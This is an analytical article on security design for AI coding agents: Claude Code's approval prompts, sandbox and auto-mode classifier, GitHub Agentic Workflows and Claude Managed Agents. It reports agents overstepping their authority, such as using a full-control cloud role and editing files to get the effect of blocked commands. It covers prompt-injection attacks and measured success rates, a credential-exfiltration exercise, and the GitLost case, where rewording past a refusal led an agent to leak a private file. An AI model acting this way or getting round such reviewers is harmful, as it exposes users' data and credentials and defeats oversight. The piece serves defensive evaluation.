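If the operating system had enforced the file rule, the agent's second attempt would have failed like its first, however well the model reasoned about the shell. But the app being built may need those keys to run. If the operating system hides them from everything the agent starts, the agent can't test the parts of the app that use the cloud account, and the user will be tempted to lift the block.

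Removing the keys has the same drawback but doesn't depend on anyone having written the rule correctly. It would also have reduced the harm from the Claude Code flaws, because the attacker's command could not have stolen a key that wasn't on the computer. A sandbox around the agent's shell might not have contained that command, because the harness itself ran it.

The tests could still run with the kind of key Willison recommends, one for a non-production account with a spending limit. The owner would have to cancel the key after the theft. The spending limit does not protect the data in the account, so a test account containing copies of real customer records would still be worth stealing from.

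Google's hosted version of the Antigravity agent avoids part of this dilemma. It runs in a sandbox on Google's machines, and the developer can use a credential proxy to keep keys out of the sandbox. But Schmid notes in *Gemini Managed Agents* that these sandboxes can contact any site by default. If a developer sets up the proxy but leaves the network open, a hijacked agent can't take the keys from the sandbox, but it can still send the source code to any site.

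## Claude Code: approval prompts, a sandbox and an automatic reviewer

Unlike Antigravity's file rule, many guards fail only some of the time, so their value depends on how often they fail. Anthropic has measured this for Claude Code and published the results, including several that are unfavorable to the product. Claude Code started with approval prompts. Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in October 2025 and auto mode in March 2026. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

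### Approval prompts

At first, Claude Code could read files without asking but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who can read a command and judge what it will do. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

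An approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of the prompts. To test whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic used a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

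Fatigue explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Shorter sessions would not have solved the problem, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful when they do. But they would have to refuse dangerous commands nearly four times as often as the testers did to catch half of them.

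Reading an approval prompt with fresh attention doesn't help much, partly because the prompt often leaves out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 31 in which the prompt gave too little information, such as a request to run a setup script without showing what the script would do.

Developers also seem to treat an agent's actions as less important than its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so the knowledge didn't necessarily make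 them careless.

People may also review code less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months. The reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved during that period, which would justify some of the change.

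An alternative is to let people set the rules in advance, when they aren't in the middle of a task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required. One was reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. People approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Many of these actions were easy to approve because they looked helpful.

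By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either used the mode that skips every approval prompt or turned off prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. Newer safeguards should therefore be compared mainly with developers who approve commands without reading them or have turned the prompts off, rather than with developers who study each command.

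### The sandbox

The sandbox, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, was the company's first remedy for approval fatigue. The operating system lets the agent's commands write only inside the project folder and contact only approved sites, so Claude Code can run them without asking. If a command needs anything else, the user gets a prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

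Fewer prompts could make the remaining ones more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that asking about every risky action can be less safe than asking about only some of them. The result comes from a model of people, but the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so it supports the other side of the debate as much as it supports hardening. Anthropic needed something more because users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and work that needs the wider network or the rest of the computer can't run inside it. The sandbox also still depends partly on approvals. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command, and a careless click or a persuasive injected instruction can get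 that process to run a command without them.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default for individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks. The harness first applies the user's own permission rules, except those broad enough to allow arbitrary code. It then allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and reverse them with version control. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

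The classifier has two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision. Using the slower second stage only for blocked actions saves money, because most actions pass the first. The second stage also reduces unnecessary interruptions. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

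The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The explanations are left out so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and leaving out the results keeps most hostile text away from it. A separate scanner checks the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an injected instruction.

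The classifier has more than 20 default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, switching off security logs, and sending internal data outside. A user's request can override most of these rules if it is specific enough. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, a command that can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. No request can override the built-in rule against exfiltration.

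When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This partly answers Zechner's worry about retries, because an agent can't keep trying variations on a blocked command indefinitely.

### Accidents and overeager agents

Auto mode is mainly meant to stop overeager agents, which understand the task and are trying to help but go further than the user would have allowed. At Anthropic, it stopped an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

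Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions. It missed about 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, so the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

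Auto mode did much better than the human testers. Anthropic gave it the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. About 11% got through, compared with 86% for the testers, or roughly an eighth as many. If the agent's access stays the same, the expected loss from such commands falls by the same proportion.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. The percentages also depend on which sessions get flagged, so flagging more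 harmless sessions in auto mode would lower its percentage even if the mode were no safer.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable level of risk was not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. Among the changes it did check, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

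These tasks concentrated on the weakness Anthropic had already described, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about everyday work. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since April. But the result shows that a developer who gives vague instructions on important systems should expect much less than 83% protection. The file edits also matter, because agents sometimes edited a file to get the effect of a command that wasn't available.

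Another weakness comes from judging a command by its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing old build files. Each project defines what the command does, so it can delete only those files in one project and delete the source code and its history in another. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode as the reviewer, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Both the agent and the reviewer used models from other companies, so the result doesn't measure Claude Code as Anthropic sells it. But even a better model would have this weakness whenever the reviewer can't see what the tool will do.

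Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% in those tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% in a broader set that they hadn't designed around hidden effects. Caper rarely blocked harmless versions of the same tools. This supports the view that guards can still improve a lot. But Caper needs a sandbox without network access, since it can't take back data that has already left.

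The case for hardening against accidents is strong, because auto mode does much better than the review most people actually give and takes little of their time. Willison, in a 2026 post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts this even though he distrusts such guards against attackers. Anthropic, however, describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who check every action, and still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

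### Prompt injection

An attacker will disguise actions that an overeager agent would usually take openly. Anthropic generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, many of them disguised, and the first published version of auto mode missed 5.7% of the 1,000.

Anthropic then had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

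None of Trajectory Labs' 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

However, this test shows little about how much auto mode helps, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode or permission prompts. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in the same test's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%.

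The attacks were also fixed in advance and tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can study the current product. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each reported rate came from only five runs.

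Both results can be right, because the 720 attempts give an average over a set of prepared attacks, whereas Rehberger's figure is for one attack that a skilled person developed for the purpose. An attacker doesn't have to use an average attack, so a low average is good evidence of protection against people who reuse old attacks, but much weaker evidence of protection against someone willing to spend weeks on a new one. The average also doesn't cover flaws in the harness, such as those that took effect before Claude Code's trust prompt.

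### What repeated attempts do

In published tests, the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds has been lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. At a 0.1% success rate per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7 over 100 attempts is 5–6%, even with an attacker who adapted.

Rounding could explain this difference, since a rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%, but it can't explain the results The Decoder reported for an older model, Opus 4.5, from another Gray Swan test.

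| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |

The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 19 out of 20 situations are safe and that attacks in the twentieth succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker would have succeeded in only 4.3% of them, and even unlimited attempts wouldn't get past 5%. An attacker who adapts can use each failure to improve the next attempt, but in these tests that didn't offset the effect of this uneven risk.

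This is good news for hardening, but only against one persistent attacker. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page is attacking everyone whose agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect ten victims on average, whether or not the agents' responses are independent. A developer also can't easily tell whether their project is the one in 20 that is easy to attack.

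Attack success rates are still falling. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With 10,000 targets, that would reduce the expected number of victims from 550 to 200, so an attacker who needed only one would still be likely to succeed.

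### When the user gives the instruction

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, which they did. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but it included a step for Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic tested the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

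This failure is different in kind from the 0.1% above, because model-layer defences are meant to catch actions the user didn't ask for, and here the user gave the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credential file out of reach or by blocking the transfer whatever its reason.

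That conclusion now looks slightly too strong, because a guard doesn't have to defer to the user on everything. Auto mode, released a month later, has an exfiltration rule that applies even when the user asks for the transfer. If the classifier recognises the exfiltration, it should block it.

But the classifier still has to recognise the transfer, and Anthropic's published tests of auto mode don't include the February prompt. The user can also remove the rule by accident, by writing their own list of absolute prohibitions and forgetting to include the defaults. An organisation can avoid this by forbidding actions with ordinary permission rules, which the harness applies before the classifier and the user can't override. These rules match commands by their wording, though, so they have the same gaps as other rules of that kind.

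For most other harms, a specific request still overrides the block, even if the user pasted it from text someone else wrote. This is hard to avoid, since a coding agent that refused its owner's requests to delete things would be annoying to use. Better detection doesn't help when the guard is meant to allow the action, but giving the agent a credential that doesn't permit deletion still protects the data.

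### Stacking several guards

The chance that two guards both miss an attack is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses an attack *that got past the first*. The usual argument for stacking guards multiplies their overall miss rates instead. This is correct only if their failures are independent, meaning that attacks that get past the first guard are no more or less likely than other attacks to get past the second.

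In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' refusals had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of those (13.6%). They refused only six, probably because commands that look harmless to a model tend to look harmless to a person too. Requiring approval from both would therefore have reduced failures only from 116 to 110.

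Anthropic designed auto mode with this problem in mind. The scanner reads the output of the agent's tools, but the classifier doesn't, so text that deceives the scanner and the agent can't directly deceive the classifier. This should make their failures less similar. It doesn't help when both rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the user's instructions are safe or that the text of a command shows what it will do. In the broader set of tests by Wu and colleagues, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm without any reviewer. Five different reviewers that judged by text reduced this only to between 14.8% and 18.8%, so adding another of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

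A sandbox complements a reviewer better because it fails for different reasons, such as a bug in its code or an allowlist that permits too much. In the February exercise, egress control could have blocked the transfer even if nobody noticed that the instructions were malicious. But a sandbox isn't fully independent either if the user who approves commands can also approve running them outside it.

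Anthropic similarly recommends containing the agent's environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. It describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. Claude Code's defaults don't follow this advice, since new sessions start with auto mode on and the sandbox off.

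## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent that holds no secrets

When Claude Code's reviewer keeps blocking an agent, the harness can go back to asking the user, but an agent that runs overnight on a server has no user to ask. GitHub runs such agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Its engineers assumed from the start that attackers would hijack some of these agents, so they keep credentials out of the agents' environment and let them propose changes but not make them.

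### One trust domain

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs on GitHub Actions, a service that automates work on a repository (a project's files and their history). A developer lists the steps of a workflow, and GitHub runs them on a virtual machine whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a proposed change to the code. Workflows typically build the program, test it and publish new releases. Publishing requires a credential, so the virtual machine often holds one.

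GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in a workflow runs in the same trust domain by default. Any process on the machine can read the credentials in environment variables and configuration files, and can contact any site. This suits ordinary automation, where the developer chooses every step and each does the same thing every time. GitHub considers this sharing a feature because it makes steps fast and easy to combine.

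It suits an agent much less. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. If a workflow starts an agent to sort new issues, the agent reads strangers' text on a machine that may also hold the key for publishing releases. A hijacked agent could search the machine for that key and post it in a public comment. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build automation, notes that agents there often have a repository token, a shell and a way to post in public, so they meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

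When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a repository, Actions normally gives the workflow that tests the change no secrets and no write access to the repository. But GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that permissions differ for other events, including the new issues and comments that an issue-sorting agent responds to.

### Where the credentials are

In Agentic Workflows, a developer writes the agent's instructions in ordinary English, with settings at the top of the file. A compiler turns this file into a standard Actions workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler's strict mode, which is on by default, rejects any workflow that gives the agent write access to the repository or allows wildcard network access.

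The agent runs in its own container on the virtual machine. It still needs the internet, outside tools and a language model, and it gets each of them through a separate container that GitHub's engineers trust:

- The firewall passes the agent's web traffic only to sites on an allow-list. The developer can add ready-made groups of sites, such as those that supply Python packages.
- The gateway connects the agent to tools that use the MCP standard. It starts each tool's server in a container of its own, and it alone holds the tools' credentials. The agent can ask the GitHub tool to fetch an issue without ever having the token that the tool uses.
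- The API proxy is a credential proxy for the language model. It alone holds the model provider's key.

The proxy protects the key from theft but not from misuse. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't authenticate requests from code already running in the agent's container, so any program the agent starts may also be able to use the model. To limit the cost, GitHub by default stops a run at 1,000 AI Credits ($10). It also skips the agent once a workflow has used 5,000 credits in a day, so the bill for one hijacked workflow should stay near $50 a day.

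Files were harder to deal with because a coding agent needs the compilers, interpreters and scripts already on the virtual machine. An empty container would be safer, but GitHub would have to reinstall these tools inside it and open the firewall to more download sites. GitHub calls this "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Its engineers gave the agent read-only access to the machine's whole file system, then covered selected folders with empty ones. The agent can therefore run the machine's copy of Python but can't read the original contents of the covered folders.

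This is the weakest part of the design on paper, because the list of folders to cover is a deny-list, and the agent can read a credential in any folder that nobody thought to cover. The project's documentation describes a version that exposes only some of the system's directories, which is closer to an allow-list, but it also lets the agent write to the machine's home directory and temporary folder. Neither version protects a key that a developer has saved in the repository by mistake, since the agent has to read the repository to do its work. "Zero secrets" is a fair description of what GitHub gives the agent, but the agent may still find secrets that other people have left where it can read them.

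### Three layers

GitHub's engineers divide the protections into three layers, each of which limits the damage when the one above it fails.

| Layer, from the top | What it controls | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The order of the stages, and what each stage may pass to the next | A badly designed stage, or a bug in how the system enforces the order |
| Configuration | Which components exist, which of them can communicate, and which tokens each one gets | A mistaken or overly generous setting |
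| Substrate | The separation between containers, and the route their network traffic takes | A flaw in the hardware, the virtual machine, the operating system's kernel, the container software, the firewall or the gateway |

Suppose the planning layer fails and the agent's stage passes on a comment that the system should have checked. The configuration layer still gives the agent's container no token for writing to GitHub, so the agent can't make changes directly. Now suppose the configuration is wrong too, and the firewall allows a site the attacker controls. The agent can then send out whatever it can read, but the substrate still prevents it from reading the gateway's memory, where the tool credentials are, even if the attacker can run any code inside the agent's container.

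If the agent's code breaks out of its container into the virtual machine, it may reach the tokens in the other containers, and GitHub says the higher layers' guarantees may not hold. The substrate also can't correct a bad setting. If a developer loads a powerful token into the agent's own container, the kernel will still separate that container from the others, but this won't keep the token from the agent.

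The layers fail for different reasons, since text that changes the model's behavior has no effect on the kernel. But they aren't fully independent, because the same developer configures both upper layers and may misjudge the same risk in both.

### Proposed changes

An agent without credentials can still do harm if it can post. GitHub's examples are an agent that floods a project's maintainers with pointless issues and one that adds offensive links to the project's pages. The agent therefore has only read access to GitHub while it runs. To change something, it calls a tool that saves the proposed change, which can take effect only after the agent has stopped.

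Ordinary code then filters the proposals by type, number and content. For example, the developer might allow only comments and pull requests (proposed code changes), and at most three pull requests per run. The content filters can remove links and known secret values. GitHub looks for secrets by matching their exact text, and describes this as protection against accidental leaks.

In a separate job, a second model examines the proposals, any code changes and the agent's original prompt. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the agent's task. If it finds a problem, the workflow ends by default before anything reaches the repository. This model can't write to the repository, but it can misjudge, like Claude Code's classifier. Its mistakes may also resemble the agent's, because it uses the same AI engine by default and reads a prompt that may contain the attacker's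 words. Developers can add conventional security scanners, which don't have this weakness.

The approved proposals go to jobs that each hold only the permission they need. For example, the job that posts comments can write to issues but can't change code. This removes most of the confused deputy problem, because the agent that reads strangers' text can't write, and the jobs that can write never take instructions directly from an issue. Those jobs still act on the agent's proposals, so a hijacked agent can misuse any type of change the developer has allowed.

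### A hidden instruction, stage by stage

A public software project might use an agent to sort new issues. The developer lets it post one comment per issue and add labels. A stranger could then file a believable bug report with hidden instructions for the agent to find the project's publishing key, post it, and add a line to the project's code.

Before the agent starts, the workflow checks the role of whoever triggered it and then cleans up the text of the issue. It turns hidden HTML comments into visible text, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts very long passages, but it doesn't remove instructions written in plain English.

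The agent's GitHub tools also filter content by author. In a public repository, they show the agent only material from the project's owners, members and collaborators by default. This would block the stranger's issue, but a project that wants the agent to help with strangers' issues has to relax the rule. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests a middle setting for this job, which admits regular contributors but excludes anonymous first-time accounts. In the example, the developer admits everyone, and the agent obeys the hidden text.

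While it runs, the hijacked agent can execute any code in its container, read the project, use up the run's budget and write anything in its proposals. It can't find the publishing key, because the key isn't in its container. The firewall also stops it from sending files to the attacker's server, unless that server is on the list of permitted sites. It could still send files to a permitted site that accepts uploads, but here the attacker would gain little because the code is already public.

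When the agent stops, it has left three proposals: a comment, a label and a code change. The filters reject the code change because the developer allowed only comments and labels. They also remove any unapproved link from the comment. They can't check whether the comment is true, so a false statement that the bug is already fixed might get through unless the second model flags it. A maintainer who notices the comment can delete it.

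In an ordinary workflow with the publishing key in an environment variable, the same instruction could have let the attacker steal the key and send a malicious release to everyone who uses the software. The attacker may be just as likely to hijack the agent in either case, but can do much less damage when the agent doesn't hold the key.

Allowing pull requests as well would have added risk, because a hijacked agent could then propose a change with a subtle flaw. GitHub advises people to review changes before merging them, but the 400 people Yu and colleagues followed became more lenient reviewers with practice. Once someone merges the change, its code can run in the project's ordinary automation, where it may share a machine with secrets.

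### GitLost

In July 2026, the security firm Noma showed that the safety of such a workflow depends heavily on what the agent can read. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow much like the one above, except that its agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Noma's researchers filed an issue in a public repository, written as a routine request from a colleague. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. The researchers used their own repositories, so nobody's real data leaked.

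The agent didn't need to steal a credential to leak the data, because the workflow allowed it to read the file and post a comment. A single comment was within the filters' limits on type and number, and the file could be private without containing a password.

The model refused at first, but the researchers tried variations until a small change in wording got it to comply. This supports Zechner's point about repeated attempts, because apart from the refusal, nothing between the private file and the public comment depended on what the instruction said.

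It is less clear how much of this was GitHub's fault. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames both a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could bypass through wording. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and a developer has to set up additional authentication before it can read other private repositories, so somebody must have widened the access. But the setting that limits the agent to particular repositories defaults to "all", so it adds no further limit if a developer supplies a broad token and leaves the default unchanged.

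GitHub's description of the product also makes the mistake easy to make. On its project page, GitHub presents six layers of defence as an answer to Willison's three conditions but defines private data as "secrets and credentials". Willison's condition covers any private data, including the files the agent leaked here. Elsewhere, GitHub advises that the easiest way to stop an agent from leaking sensitive data is not to give it access, which fits this case better.

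The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not added the documentation warning Noma suggested. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated the documentation but not issued a security advisory.

### A rule that would have stopped it

A fix in code seems possible, and GitHub's researchers have built part of one. The filter on authors comes from a security model called decentralized information flow control, in which every piece of data carries two sets of tags. Integrity tags record how far to trust the data, and secrecy tags record which private sources it came from. A small program compares the tags each time the agent reads or writes, without having to interpret the text.

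For writing, the secrecy rule is

S(agent) ⊆ S(destination),

which means that every secrecy tag on the agent must also be on the place it writes to. In Noma's test, the agent would have carried a tag for the private repository, whereas a public issue carries no secrecy tags. The set {private repository} is not a subset of the empty set, so the program would have refused the comment, however politely anyone had worded the request.

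The project enforces only the integrity half of this model. GitHub Next says that it tracks the secrecy tags but doesn't yet act on them, and that the filter therefore "cannot prevent leaks across repos". If the secrecy rule were enforced, an agent with access to private repositories couldn't reply to a public issue at all, even with an answer that revealed nothing. An organisation that wanted both private access and public replies would probably need two agents.

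GitHub may have partly addressed this since. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the version released on October 28 includes enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

### Other changes in 2026

Agentic workflows used to need a personal access token, a long-lived credential that a developer had to create and store. Since June, they have been able to use the token built into GitHub Actions instead (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). The old token was outside the agent's container, but it was still one more secret that could leak.

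The October release also lets developers run the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a flaw in the container software alone should no longer be enough for the agent to escape. GitHub still lists this option as a preview on compatible machines. Rojas adds that developers can require a person's approval before any job that writes.

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't extend to direct write permissions or custom jobs that a developer puts in a workflow. A developer can use either to get around an inconvenient limit, much as Claude Code's users turn off prompts, but the exception stays in the workflow's file, where a colleague can find it.

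GitHub also plans to change the ordinary workflows that made the special design necessary. The Actions roadmap it published in March (GitHub, 2026) includes credentials with a narrower scope and enforceable network limits. These would help against malicious packages as well as hijacked agents.

### Logs and usefulness

GitHub's engineers write that an agent without secrets may still misuse its tools or try to break out, and that agents have "a surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for finishing a task. The system therefore records network traffic at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway. It also logs some sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables. Since nobody watches the agent work, these records may be the only way to find out what it did, but someone has to review them, and they can't undo a leak.

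Some large customers think such a restricted agent is worth having. In its June announcement of the public preview, GitHub (2026) quotes the chief technology officer for engineering at the retailer Marks & Spencer, who says that agents now finish in minutes work that used to take hours. GitHub chose this testimonial, and Rojas notes that the company has not published adoption figures since the October release.

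The design suits the jobs that customers describe, such as sorting issues, maintaining dependencies and fixing vulnerabilities, because each ends in a comment or a proposed change that can wait until the agent has stopped. An agent that repairs a running service can't delay its changes this way, because it has to see the effect of one before deciding what to do next.

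## Claude Managed Agents: credentials kept outside the sandbox

Unlike GitHub's agents, agents in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents can make changes as they work. The service entered public beta in April 2026. Anthropic runs the agent, and the customer supplies the task, tools and credentials. The agent's code can use those credentials on outside services but can't read them.

### One container for everything

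According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version of the service put the harness, the record of the session and the code Claude wrote into a single container. This was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design connections between services.

The credentials were in the container too, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker who got the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

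Security was only one of the problems. If the container failed, the session was lost. An engineer investigating a stuck session had to open a shell in a container that often held customer data, which in practice ruled out debugging. A customer who wanted Claude to work inside a private network had to either connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness in their own network.

Anthropic dealt with all of these by separating the parts. The harness now runs outside the sandbox and calls it like any other tool, sending a command and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, Claude receives an error and can request a new one. The session's record is stored apart from both, so a replacement harness can read it and continue the session.

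The change also made the service faster. The wait for the first token of the model's reply fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed. Under the old design, every session had to wait for its container, even if it never ran any code. Now Claude starts reasoning while the container is starting, and sessions that use no tools skip the container, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains.

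These figures measure how soon a reply begins, which may be a small part of a long job. Coding sessions may also gain less than others. According to *Managed Agents*, a reference Anthropic supplies to coding agents, a session with attached files or repositories has to wait until they are all in place. Still, Anthropic didn't have to give up speed to move the credentials out of the sandbox.

### The trouble with narrow tokens

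Anthropic decided against keeping the tokens in the container with limited permissions. It calls limiting them an obvious mitigation, but objects that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that Claude keeps getting smarter.

An engineer who decides that a narrow token is safe is predicting the worst that anyone could do with it. For example, a token that can only edit one repository may also expose other keys, because the edited code may later run in an automated build that holds them. A more capable model is more likely to notice such a connection, so a token may stop being safe enough when the model is upgraded.

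Anthropic had already seen one assumption about its models become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, which made the resets unnecessary. An outdated assumption about an access token could do more damage than an unnecessary reset.

Narrow tokens are still useful despite this argument. The outside service enforces the scope, so a read-only token stays read-only however clever the model is. However, the engineer's estimate of what somebody could achieve with the permitted actions can go out of date. Moving the token out of the sandbox doesn't solve that problem, because a hijacked agent can still request the same actions through a proxy. A hidden token with broad permissions could easily be more dangerous than a visible one with narrow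 permissions.

Customers therefore still need to choose a credential's scope carefully before handing it over. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* tells them to use the minimum permissions, though it lists the same permission for copying a private repository as for proposing changes to it. *Managed Agents* describes a more precise kind of GitHub token, which can let the agent read a repository without pushing changes to it. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki from April 2026, notes that if a Slack token allows both reading and posting, Anthropic's credential store can't restrict it to reading.

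### Two ways to keep a token out

The customer supplies a token when attaching a Git repository, and Anthropic uses it to copy the files into the sandbox before the agent starts. The agent can then pull and push with ordinary Git commands without ever handling the token.

The engineers wrote that they "wire" the token "into the local git remote", the setting that tells Git where to send changes. Git normally keeps that setting in a plain file inside the project, so any code in the sandbox could read a token written there. *Accessing GitHub* says that Anthropic doesn't return the token in its API responses, but it doesn't say whether code in the sandbox can read it.

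According to *Managed Agents*, the token "is never placed inside the container". A proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the Git request has left the container, so code in the sandbox can't read it. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for cloud sessions of Claude Code. This is consistent with the engineers' account if the setting in the sandbox points to the proxy. Alternatively, the engineers may have been describing an earlier version.

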